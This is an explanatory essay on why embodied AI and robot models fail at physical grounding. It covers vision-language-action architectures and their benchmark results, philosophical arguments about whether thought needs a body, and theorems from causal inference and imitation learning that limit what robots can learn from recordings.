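# Failures of embodied intelligence: how physical grounding limits what AI systems can learn and reason about

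## What grounding means and how today's robots are built

Embodied AI systems sense and act through a body, usually a robot's. Engineers increasingly build them by connecting large models trained on text and pictures from the internet to robot arms, hands and legs. These models describe the physical world well, and most can produce a sensible list of steps for clearing a table. But the robots they control still make mistakes that no person who could write that list would make. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a trial in which a robot arm was told to put all the fruit into a basket. It packed a lemon, then closed its gripper on empty air where the second fruit had always been in training.

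The arm packed both fruits when both were on the table, so it was not broken. When the camera image showed no second fruit, something went wrong between the image and the movement.

Grounding is the link between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things in the world they are about. A person connects the word "lemon" to a colour, a weight, a smell and a way of holding the fruit, while a model trained only on text connects it primarily to other words. Philosophers have long argued over whether that can be enough, and call this the symbol grounding problem. A robot needs grounding to follow instructions, because it has to match the word "lemon" to the right patch of its camera image and use that patch to determine where to move its hand.

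An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, real or simulated, so that its actions change what it senses next. A program that steers a simulated arm is an embodied agent, since pushing a simulated cup changes the next picture it receives. The last condition excludes a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph of a table, because its answers don't change the photograph.

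An affordance is something an object lets a particular body do with it, so the same object can have different affordances for different bodies. A five-fingered hand can tie a ribbon into a bow, while a suction cup can at best lift the ribbon off the table. Proprioception is a body's sense of its own position and movement, which lets people touch their noses with their eyes shut. Robots get it from sensors in their joints. They need it to move smoothly, but it also allows a robot to run through a familiar motion regardless of what the camera shows, which is roughly how the researchers explain the grasp at empty air.

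### The planner and the action model

Many current robots divide the work between two models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The VLM acts as a planner when it decides the steps of a task and leaves the movements to another component. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family is a well-documented example. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by the Gemini Robotics Team, describes how the whole system handles a request.

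A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast and chooses suitable clothes. It writes a plan in ordinary English, with steps like "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and passes a step to the VLA much as a computer program calls a tool. The VLA splits the step into pieces that each take a few seconds of movement, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can also write itself a smaller instruction, such as "close the gripper", before it produces the numbers that drive the joints. The VLA then uses new readings from the cameras and joint sensors to choose its next movement, while the planner uses its view of the scene for success detection, checking whether the jacket is in the suitcase and whether it is time for the next step.

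The two loops run at different speeds. The inner loop, which goes from perception to action, has to be quick. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reports that the full cycle takes 250 milliseconds in a 2025 version that runs on the robot's own hardware. This delay doesn't set the command rate, because a VLA can produce a short burst of commands from each observation of the scene. The motors therefore receive new instructions many times a second, even when the observation is slightly old. The outer loop, in which the planner checks the result and picks a step, can be slower.

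The two models communicate in sentences, which lets engineers easily swap one component for another. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* lists a specialised grasping model and the robot's own hardware interface as things the planner can call instead of a VLA. But a sentence like "pack the rain jacket" contains no information about how slippery the jacket is or how hard to squeeze it, so only the VLA can hold that knowledge.

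Later versions keep the division between planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a version whose planner tracks progress through tasks of several minutes and can correct a step that fails. The robot no longer has to stop moving while the planner reasons about the next step, according to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots*. Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, again pairs a model that plans from instructions and camera video with one that generates movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

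The July 2026 planner is better at detecting when an action should end than at judging how much of a task the body has completed. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model scores 91.3% on identifying the moment when an action should stop or is complete, with an average error of about one second. When asked to place a task's progress in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it picks the right band 57.4% of the time. Guessing would get about 20% if the bands were equally common.

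Some robots have no separate planner. The lemon-packing arm ran on a single VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which received the whole instruction directly.

### Where the action model comes from

Engineers build a VLA from a VLM, which normally produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Early VLAs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA treated movement as more text. Engineers divided the range of motion in each direction into numbered bins, and the model learned to output the right numbers for a given image and instruction. Generating movements this way is slow for a large model, so many newer VLAs attach a separate output module that generates smooth, continuous movements, often by starting from random noise and refining it into a trajectory. Engineers also tend to use small VLMs and low-resolution images, because a large model would respond too slowly to control a robot. They then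 train the model on a mix of robot recordings and ordinary image-and-text data so that it keeps its general knowledge.

These savings can make a model worse at locating objects. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* imitated them one at a time on InternVL-3.5, an openly available VLM, and measured how well it could locate places in an image from a description. The score fell from 27.5 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to 6.0 with 2 billion. Extra training on spatial and robot data raised it to 29.5, but restricting the model to a single image of 224 by 224 pixels then lowered it to 7.5. These were question-and-answer tests without a robot arm, so they can't prove that blurry input causes bad grasps. They do show that a robot's model may fail to find an object for reasons that have little to do with physical experience.

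The robot recordings are mostly used for imitation learning, which means training a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. A policy is the learned rule that determines what a robot does next from what it senses; a VLA is one kind. Typically, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands at every instant. Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs something close to the stored commands when given the stored images and positions. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 data covers thousands of tasks on three types of robot, but Parada reports that the on-device version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed body with typically fewer than 200 examples. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that training now also uses video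 examples and simulation, and that the model had specific training for every task in Google's demonstration video.

Researchers test robots on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Testers set up the scene, give the instruction, let the robot run until it finishes or time runs out, and mark the attempt as a pass or a fail. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. This measure treats a robot that sorts seven shirts out of eight the same as one that never moves, so *Gemini Robotics 1.5* mainly uses a progress score, which gives partial credit, on a benchmark of 230 tasks. The team also alternated the competing models on the same robot, so that a worn part or a change in the light would affect all of them. During development, the team ran over 90% of its tests in simulation, after checking that simulated and real tests ranked models in much the same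 order.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on "kitting" at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order the assembly line needed. This result is more impressive than most laboratory numbers because it comes from active production lines, but Infobae doesn't say how many attempts the robots made. If they succeeded 24 times out of 25, the 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 99%. If they succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, it would be about 95% to 97%.

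The success rate also depends on the test conditions. The Apollo humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and off the floor in 45.7%, according to Innovation Post, though both tasks count as "picking up an object". A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets is called distribution shift. A policy that does very well in scenes resembling its training recordings can do terribly when somebody moves the table.

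### Three separations

Reasoning and physical interaction can come apart in at least three places.

A model learns without acting when its knowledge comes from text, images or recordings that it had no part in causing. If an operator records a hundred careful runs of lifting a cup and never drops it, the recordings contain no example of what to do when a cup rolls across the table, and the policy trained on them has never set one rolling itself. According to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says that robots still learn much less efficiently than humans, who can adjust after a single mistake. Practice in simulation blurs the boundary between learning with and without acting. If the policy controls the simulated robot and its own errors feed back into training, it is learning by acting,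 although in an imitation of the world.

Planning without feedback happens later, while the robot is working. The planner does not sense, or does not check, what its commands did, so even a flawless plan can fail. In the suitcase example, the rain jacket might slide off the edge of the case as the gripper lets go. A planner that treats the step as done will order the robot to close the lid, and every later step will be based on the wrong location for the jacket.

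In control without understanding, the policy reaches and grasps smoothly but has lost, or does not use, the meaning of the scene and the instruction. In one simulated test, GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from the chip company Nvidia, had learned to fetch a red object from the lower position. When researchers moved the red object to the upper position, the robot went for the correct object in only 5% of attempts, where chance would give 50%. A score that far below chance means that the word "red" was strongly affecting the arm, by triggering a downward reach. This is shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but does not cause it.

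One robot can have all of these problems at once, along with hardware failures such as a slipping motor, a loose cable or a dropped connection. Dropped connections are a current concern because Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and UA.News notes that this delays the processing of commands. In a hardware failure, the body or the link to it does not properly carry out a command that suited the scene, whereas in a grounding failure the body does exactly what the command specified, but the command was wrong for the scene.

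Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by keeping every object within the positions the arm has already learned to reach, a precaution that *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls kinematic isolation. If the arm can make the right movement but makes a wrong one, the motors are not the cause. Some failures involve both. When a motor slips and the robot drops the jacket, the fault is mechanical, but if the robot keeps packing as if the jacket were in the suitcase, its feedback has also failed. Better motors would make that second failure rarer but would not fix it.

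Failures where the robot attempts the right thing but does it badly are harder to classify. With one type of five-fingered hand, Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%, according to Innovation Post. The two tasks can be described as the reverse of each other, but screwing a bulb in requires lining up a thread that the fingers partly hide from view. The success rates fit several explanations: the model may have needed to feel the thread catch many times before it could learn the task, it may have had too few recordings of the task, the fingers may be clumsy, or the camera image may be too coarse.

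The same doubt applies to the lemon example. That arm had a body, a camera and joint sensors and still failed, so attaching a model to a robot is not enough to prevent such failures. Its designers might fix the problem with practice in the world, or with a bigger model and sharper images. Which of these failures come from a lack of physical interaction?

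## Philosophical arguments about whether thought needs a body

Philosophers and roboticists argued about whether a machine needs a body long before anyone connected a language model to a robot arm. Most of them were concerned with meaning and thought rather than with handling objects, so their arguments alone aren't enough to determine which robot failures come from a lack of physical interaction. But they disagree about what a body contributes, and some of their answers predict failures that an engineer could look for.

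### Symbols defined by other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He was writing about classical AI, in which programmers stored knowledge as symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. A programmer knows what the symbol LEMON stands for, but Harnad asked how it could stand for anything to the program.

His illustration was a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary in the hands of someone who knows no language at all. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up and finds more again. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the learner as stuck on a merry-go-round of symbols. Harnad's argument has four steps:

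1. A classical AI system has access only to symbols and to rules about their shapes.
2. Defining a symbol with other symbols gives it a meaning only if those other symbols already have one.
3. If every definition leads only to further symbols, no symbol ever gets a meaning that doesn't depend on a human reader.
4. So at least some symbols need a connection to the world that doesn't run through other symbols.

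The second step is the easiest to attack. Many philosophers hold that a word gets at least part of its meaning from its role in inference. Inference seems to supply most of the meaning of "larger", since someone who draws all the right conclusions from "A is larger than B" has little left to learn about the word. It seems to supply less of the meaning of "lemon", because someone could make every correct inference about lemons and still mistake a lime for one.

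Harnad proposed adding sensors. The system would form "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensors. It would then reduce these to "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Its elementary symbols would be attached to these categorical representations. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad thought that combining these symbols could generate the rest of a language. For example, a system that recognises horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

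Harnad's solution doesn't require much of a body. A system needs a camera and some training to recognise things, but it isn't obvious that it needs arms. A VLM trained on captioned photographs seems to come close to what Harnad wanted. His argument therefore counts mainly against text-only programs, and it doesn't explain why a robot with a camera grasped at empty air.

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it keeps classical AI's assumption that a mind is a symbol system. Modern language models don't fit that assumption either, because they compute with long lists of numbers (vectors), which training adjusts to reflect how people use words. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that replacing symbols with vectors still doesn't connect words to the things they refer to.

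### Brooks and the robot that stole drink cans

Rodney Brooks, who led a mobile robot group at MIT, thought the trouble with symbols was practical. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990): to build an intelligent system, engineers have to ground its representations in the physical world by connecting it to sensors and motors, rather than by typing in facts.

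Brooks argued that engineers should begin with sensing and moving and build everything else on top. He had two main premises, the first drawn from evolution. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do it. This is close to Moravec's paradox, that what people find easy is often hard for machines. His other premise was that mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots that reacted directly to their sensors.

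The evolutionary premise is shaky because the time evolution spent on an ability is a poor measure of how hard engineers will find it. Brooks himself considered that symbols might have been the key invention, which would let AI researchers skip the abilities that took evolution longest. He rejected this because the symbolic robots of his day performed poorly. Engineers have since built models that write fluent essays without first building anything that moves around as well as a fish. Brooks seems to have been right that perception and movement are harder than symbolic reasoning, but wrong that engineers would have to solve them first.

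Brooks based a robot design, the subsumption architecture, on the hypothesis. Its controller consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors independently. His robot Allen had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance to the obstacle, and moved Allen in the direction of the combined force. The second chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant places and steered towards them. A higher layer could override signals from a lower one, but the lower layer kept running, so Allen still dodged people while it explored.

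Herbert, a robot that wandered into offices and collected empty drink cans from desks, took the idea further. Its behaviour modules had no internal communication with one another. One module drove the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Brooks's slogan for this was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and the robot only has to sense it often enough.

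Herbert would not have made the lemon-packing arm's mistake, because its hand closed only when something broke a beam, and a missing fruit can't do that. But the hand would close on anything that did break the beam, and nobody could ask Herbert to pack the fruit. Brooks listed several unsolved problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together, and admitted he was relying on the hope that simple behaviours would add up to sophisticated ones.

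It is also unclear how much Brooks's robots show about representation. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that they contain as much or as little of it as traditional AI does, and that Brooks rejected central control rather than representation. One of the robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks spread across many small modules. On Müller's reading, the robots are good evidence that tight feedback makes a machine robust, but they provide very little evidence about meaning. Brooks has kept to his position. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently republished his 2011 paper arguing for embodied intelligence.

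### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger, attacked classical AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that a classical program needs its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, but that no rule can specify when it applies. For example, the rule "hold fragile things gently" fails when a glass is wet, so the program needs another rule for wet glass, another for wet glass with a handle, and so on without end. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress through skills, which they develop by dealing with the world through a body and mostly can't put into words. He concluded that a program made only of rules lacks the skills that every competent person has.

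Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how driving changes with experience. A learner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the traffic ahead without consulting rules.

The argument has much less force against a VLA. Nobody writes its rules, and it responds directly to camera images, which is closer to what Dreyfus thought experts do than to what he thought computers do.

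The remaining disagreement is whether skill has to come from a body's own experience. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, grants that a text-only model has no embodied know-how. But he cites experiments in which researchers adapted a text model's representations to control a body with only brief extra training, and suggests that text already provides much of the background Dreyfus had in mind. That background may not be enough for a robot, since a model can have a good representation of a light bulb and still cross the thread when screwing it in.

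### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the grounding worry to language models. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict very accurately what each person will send next. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying as one of the castaways. Small talk goes well. Then the other castaway writes that an angry bear is attacking her, that she has some sticks, and that she needs help defending herself. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it has nothing useful to offer.

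The argument behind the story depends on two definitions in *Climbing towards NLU*. A language model is any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The training data contain only the language, which is one side of that relation. If nobody can learn a relation from one side alone, a language model can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose the failure.

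The prediction has held up poorly, at least when models are tested with questions. In the original story the octopus also can't explain how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The comparison was not quite fair, because the octopus had read only two people's letters, while a language model is trained on hundreds of billions of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. This change leaves intact the intuition that the octopus means nothing by its messages, but the intuition no longer predicts anything a castaway could observe.

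The premise about learning from one side is also weaker than it looks. People who had seen bears wrote sentences about them, so patterns in those sentences carry information about the animals.

Now suppose the octopus understands every word and sends perfect instructions for a catapult. It still can't see the beach, so it doesn't know whether the rope has slipped. A human engineer at the other end of the cable would have the same problem. Without feedback, a planner can fail even if it understands everything. If the castaway kept reporting what happened, even a planner that understood nothing might get by.

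### Whether something could think without senses

Chalmers challenges an assumption that many grounding arguments share, that genuine thought requires senses. As he states the argument, language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses. To test the assumption, he imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had mental images or any senses, including a sense of its own body. Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century, a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed.

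Chalmers's own argument starts from the principle that anything people can coherently conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. People can conceive of a pure thinker, such as an AI system that does nothing but prove theorems about prime numbers, so anyone who thinks such a system is impossible has to give a reason. Chalmers considers several possible reasons, including the theories that all concepts derive from sensory experience and that all thinking involves the body. He finds it plausible that each theory is true of some thoughts, but thinks the claim that it is true of all thoughts is poorly supported. For example, the concept of red may well depend on sight, but it is hard to see how the concept of two depends on any of the senses.

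Philosophers dispute whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible, and Chalmers calls these arguments far from conclusive. Still, anyone who thinks all thought needs senses has to explain what the senses contribute to arithmetic.

One objection to the possibility of thought without a body is that every known mind has one. Chalmers agrees that a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. But he distinguishes a claim about humans from a claim about all possible thinkers, and only the second applies to AI. Aristotle and Aquinas both held that humans need senses to think and that angels don't. Known minds are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because animals with brains inherited much of their design from shared ancestors and so are hardly independent tests of what a mind requires. They are also all made of cells, yet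 few people conclude that thinking requires cells. Even if a mind without a body is possible, that is no evidence that training on text produces one.

Chalmers also concedes that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle, and that it might have only a mathematical idea of space. It couldn't think of an object in front of it as "that one". Giving it language would help in many cases, since a being that reads enough sentences about Barack Obama can start to think about him, but would help much less with colours, bodily actions and arguably space. These limits matter for a robot clearing a table, which needs to know where things are, how to move its arm and which cup is "that one".

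### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the debate uses "grounding" to mean several different things. A system can link the word "lemon" to actual lemons (referential grounding), to stored records of seeing and gripping them (sensorimotor grounding), to other words such as "sour" (relational grounding), to what a conversation partner means by it (communicative grounding), or to an entry in a database (epistemic grounding). They argue that only referential grounding gets a system out of the circle in which symbols are defined only by other symbols.

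This is a problem for Harnad's solution. Linking the word to a stored image connects one internal representation to another, but does not explain what connects the image to lemons. Resemblance might connect them, but then the image has its meaning because it resembles lemons, and the sensors are only a means of producing that resemblance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their paper in 2026. In a summary for the Brains Blog, they give two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

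A text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text, much as most people know about quarks only through books and teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning for the second condition. In this later stage of training, developers reward accurate answers, and internal states that help the model get facts right survive because they carry information about those facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Models that learned only to predict legal moves in a board game developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changes the models' output.

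If this is right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A language model doesn't gain new meanings just because engineers connect it to a robot that a separate program moves. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a more interesting case, since their training links what the robot sees and does to whether it succeeds.

Critics doubt that the two conditions are enough for meaning. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the summary, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a simple feedback device used in cruise control, to guide successful behaviour. Few people think its signals mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they claim only representation, not understanding, but that makes their conclusion much more modest than it first sounds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential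 grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Shortcut learning also makes it hard to tell what a robot's internal states represent. The simulated robot that had come to treat "red" as a cue to reach down had an internal state for the word that was useful in training whether it stood for the colour or the lower position, so past success can't determine which one it represents. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, which snap at both flies and small dark pellets. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's representations may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. A robot could then have referential grounding and still reach for the wrong thing because what it represents as "red" doesn't quite match the human concept.

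### The kitten in the gondola

The classic evidence that moving oneself matters to perception is an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein described in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963). Most of the kittens lived in the dark until they were old enough for the apparatus, and then each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. The other rode in a small gondola, connected by bars and chains that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw roughly the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten produced the movement itself.

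Held and Hein then tested how the kittens used their eyes. When an experimenter lowers a normal kitten towards a table, it stretches out its paws to meet the surface. The walking kittens learned to do this, but their passengers did not. On a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, the walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passengers chose more or less at random. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the passengers placed their paws normally.

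The experiment used only ten pairs of kittens, and the passengers weren't entirely passive. They could move their heads, and their legs inside the gondola, but their steps didn't change what they saw. They may also have been bored. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk around but had something interesting to watch also learned to avoid the deep side. So self-movement may help partly because it makes an animal pay attention.

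A robot policy trained on other people's demonstrations is only partly like the gondola kitten. A teleoperation recording pairs each image with the command that produced the next one, which is the connection the kitten was missing. The policy instead lacks practice with its own mistakes. A model that learns from ordinary video is closer to the kitten.

### What passive training leaves out

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) make a modern version of the case from neuroscience in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They call training "passive" when someone else selects the learner's data. Most robot models start with a long passive phase, dominated by text, and any later practice is usually much shorter. They argue that this reverses the human order. A child handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile", so the child can connect the word to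 something familiar. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns the word first and has to connect the handling to it later.

They support this with five examples of brain circuits:

- **Navigation.** Cells in and around the hippocampus provide a kind of internal map, which an animal keeps up to date by moving.
- **Affordances.** The brain prepares several possible actions at once, such as reaching or walking, and these compete until one wins.
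- **Exploration.** Animals estimate how much they could learn from a situation and seek out informative ones.
- **Bodily needs.** Hunger, pain and fatigue give an animal its own signals of success and failure, without a programmer to define them.
- **Telling self from world.** When the brain issues a movement command, it sends a copy to its sensory systems, which can then discount the sensations that the movement should cause.

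The last example is the most relevant to robots. A robot that sees a cup move has to work out whether it or someone else pushed the cup, and watching the cup alone isn't enough to tell.

The navigation example is less straightforward evidence for learning through a body than it first appears. Pezzulo and colleagues report that some of the map-like activity exists before an animal has explored anything, and that movement then aligns it with the world. This would fit the gondola kittens, which caught up in two days and so presumably lacked only a final adjustment. But it also means that much of an animal's knowledge of space comes from evolution, not its own experience. If an animal can inherit that structure, engineers might be able to give it to a robot another way, perhaps even by training on a lot of video.

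Pezzulo and colleagues ran no experiment on a robot, and they say it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits. Active and passive learners might even end up with similar representations of domains such as space. Chalmers cites some evidence for this. Text-only models develop representations of colours and spatial directions with nearly the same structure as those of models also trained on images.

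### Bodies for meaning, for facts and for action

The claim that meaning requires a body has the weakest support. Harnad's argument and the octopus thought experiment give good reason to think that words need some connection to the world, but an indirect connection through other people's writing may be enough. The claim is better supported for a limited set of concepts, such as colours and bodily movements, which even Chalmers thinks a mind without senses would only partly understand.

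A narrower claim is that a body is necessary for learning certain facts. The kitten experiment partly supports this, because the kittens had to learn how their own steps changed what they saw. A robot similarly has to learn how far its gripper slides on a particular jacket. In principle, a passive learner could learn this too if someone else measured the slide and wrote it down. But nobody has written down most facts of this kind, and, as a matter of mathematics, some can't be worked out from recordings alone without extra assumptions.

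The arguments best support the claim that reliable action needs current feedback from a body. Brooks's robots worked because they kept checking the world, and neither Chalmers nor Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this claim. A pure thinker could know everything about baskets in general and still not know where a particular basket is. But the lemon-packing arm showed that feedback has to influence the machine's movement as well as reach the machine.

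## Mathematical results on learning to act from recordings

Most robot policies learn from recordings of what a person did. Researchers have proved several theorems about how much a learner can learn from such recordings, with differing conclusions. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and some of these assumptions don't hold for real robots.

### Why watching can mislead

Suppose a camera films a person picking up cups while a sensor records how hard they grip. Half of the cups are wet. The person can feel which cups are wet, and grips those hard and the dry ones softly. Wet and dry cups look the same on camera, and the recordings don't include what the person feels. The table shows how often a cup falls in each case.

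| | Hard grip | Soft grip |
|---|---|---|
| Wet cup | 20% | 90% |
| Dry cup | 2% | 5% |

The recordings show only two of these four numbers, because the demonstrator always grips wet cups hard and dry cups softly. There, 20% of cups fall from a hard grip and 5% from a soft one, so a soft grip looks safer to the learner.

But if the learner then uses one grip on every cup, the results are very different:

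- Always gripping softly drops ½ × 90% + ½ × 5% = 47.5% of the cups.
- Always gripping hard drops ½ × 20% + ½ × 2% = 11% of the cups.

The learner has the ranking backwards because the demonstrator saves hard grips for slippery cups, which makes those grips look dangerous. Wetness affects both the demonstrator's choice of grip and the chance that the cup falls, which statisticians call confounding.

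More recordings wouldn't help, since they would only measure the 20% and 5% failure rates more precisely. The same recordings could also come from a world where every cup is dry and the demonstrator chooses a grip by tossing a coin. In that world, a hard grip makes the cup shoot out of the fingers 20% of the time, a soft grip lets it slip 5% of the time, and the soft grip really is better.

Without touch, a policy that only imitates still drops more cups than the demonstrator, even though it never compares the two grips. The demonstrator drops 12.5% of the cups. The closest copy the robot can achieve is to grip hard at random half the time, which drops 29.25%.

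A touch sensor would bring the copy back to 12.5%, although the robot still wouldn't know what happens to a wet cup in a soft grip. Without a touch sensor, the robot could still find the better grip by trying both. If it gripped 20 random cups each way, it would on average drop nine or ten with the soft grip and about two with the hard one. This works because the robot's choice of grip no longer depends on whether the cup is wet.

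### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about cause and effect, which roughly correspond to seeing, doing and imagining:

- **Seeing.** How often do cups fall when the demonstrator grips softly? In symbols, P(drop | soft) = 5%.
- **Doing.** How often would cups fall if the robot gripped all of them softly? In symbols, P(drop | do(soft)) = 47.5%.
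- **Imagining.** A wet cup has just fallen from a hard grip. Would it also have fallen from a soft one? Even all four numbers in the table can't settle this. They allow any probability from 50% to 100%, depending on how far the cups that slip from a hard grip are the same ones that slip from a soft grip.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at a higher one. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has a set of variables, a rule that computes each variable from its causes, and probabilities for the outside factors that nobody measures. An action replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. In the cup example, do(soft) replaces the demonstrator's rule "grip hard if wet" with a soft grip for every cup.

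Write M* for the true model of the world, and M ~ᵢ M* if some other model M gives the same answers as M* to every question at level i. A higher level j collapses to a lower level i when

M ~ᵢ M* implies M ~ⱼ M*, for every model M.

If doing collapsed to seeing, anyone who had watched for long enough could work out the effect of every action. The theorem states that the set of models M* for which any level collapses has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one where a collapse happens. Doing never collapses to seeing in any model, because every model has a partner that produces the same observations but different effects. The two cup worlds are one such pair.

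Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with the same reversal as the cups. In their invented population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would if they gave it to nobody. Some patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors sensibly prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have, and this makes their records misleading.

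The theorem assumes a finite set of variables and no causal loops. It also assumes that the learner has no information besides the data, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Some knowledge of what influences what is often enough. If the cup recordings included wetness, and the demonstrator occasionally used the wrong grip, a learner who knew that wetness was the only confounder could compute the effect of each grip g by averaging over wet and dry cups w:

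P(drop | do(g)) = Σ P(drop | g, w) × P(w), summed over w.

The theorem shows that a learner needs a source of causal information, and that recordings of a skilled person who reacts to things the camera misses may not be one. It doesn't rule out a language model learning about causes from text, which is full of experiments, instructions and warnings. A sentence like "wet glasses slip, so hold them firmly" contains information about the effects of acting. Learning these effects also doesn't always require a body. A passive viewer would learn the right ranking from a video of someone gripping cups at random.

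### How small mistakes add up

A robot that senses everything the demonstrator senses can still fail, because its own actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short:

1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step, measured in the situations the demonstrator meets. The task has T steps, and a bad step costs at most 1.
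2. Until its first mistake, the robot is in the same situations as the demonstrator. So the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is, on average, at most ε.
3. After that mistake, the robot may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case every remaining step is bad, and there are at most T of them.
4. Adding this up over the T steps gives an extra cost of at most T × ε × T = εT².

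With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 bad steps out of 100. This is somewhat high, since a late mistake affects few steps. If mistakes occur independently and each one ruins the rest of the task, the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and in the others around half the steps are bad on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected number to about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

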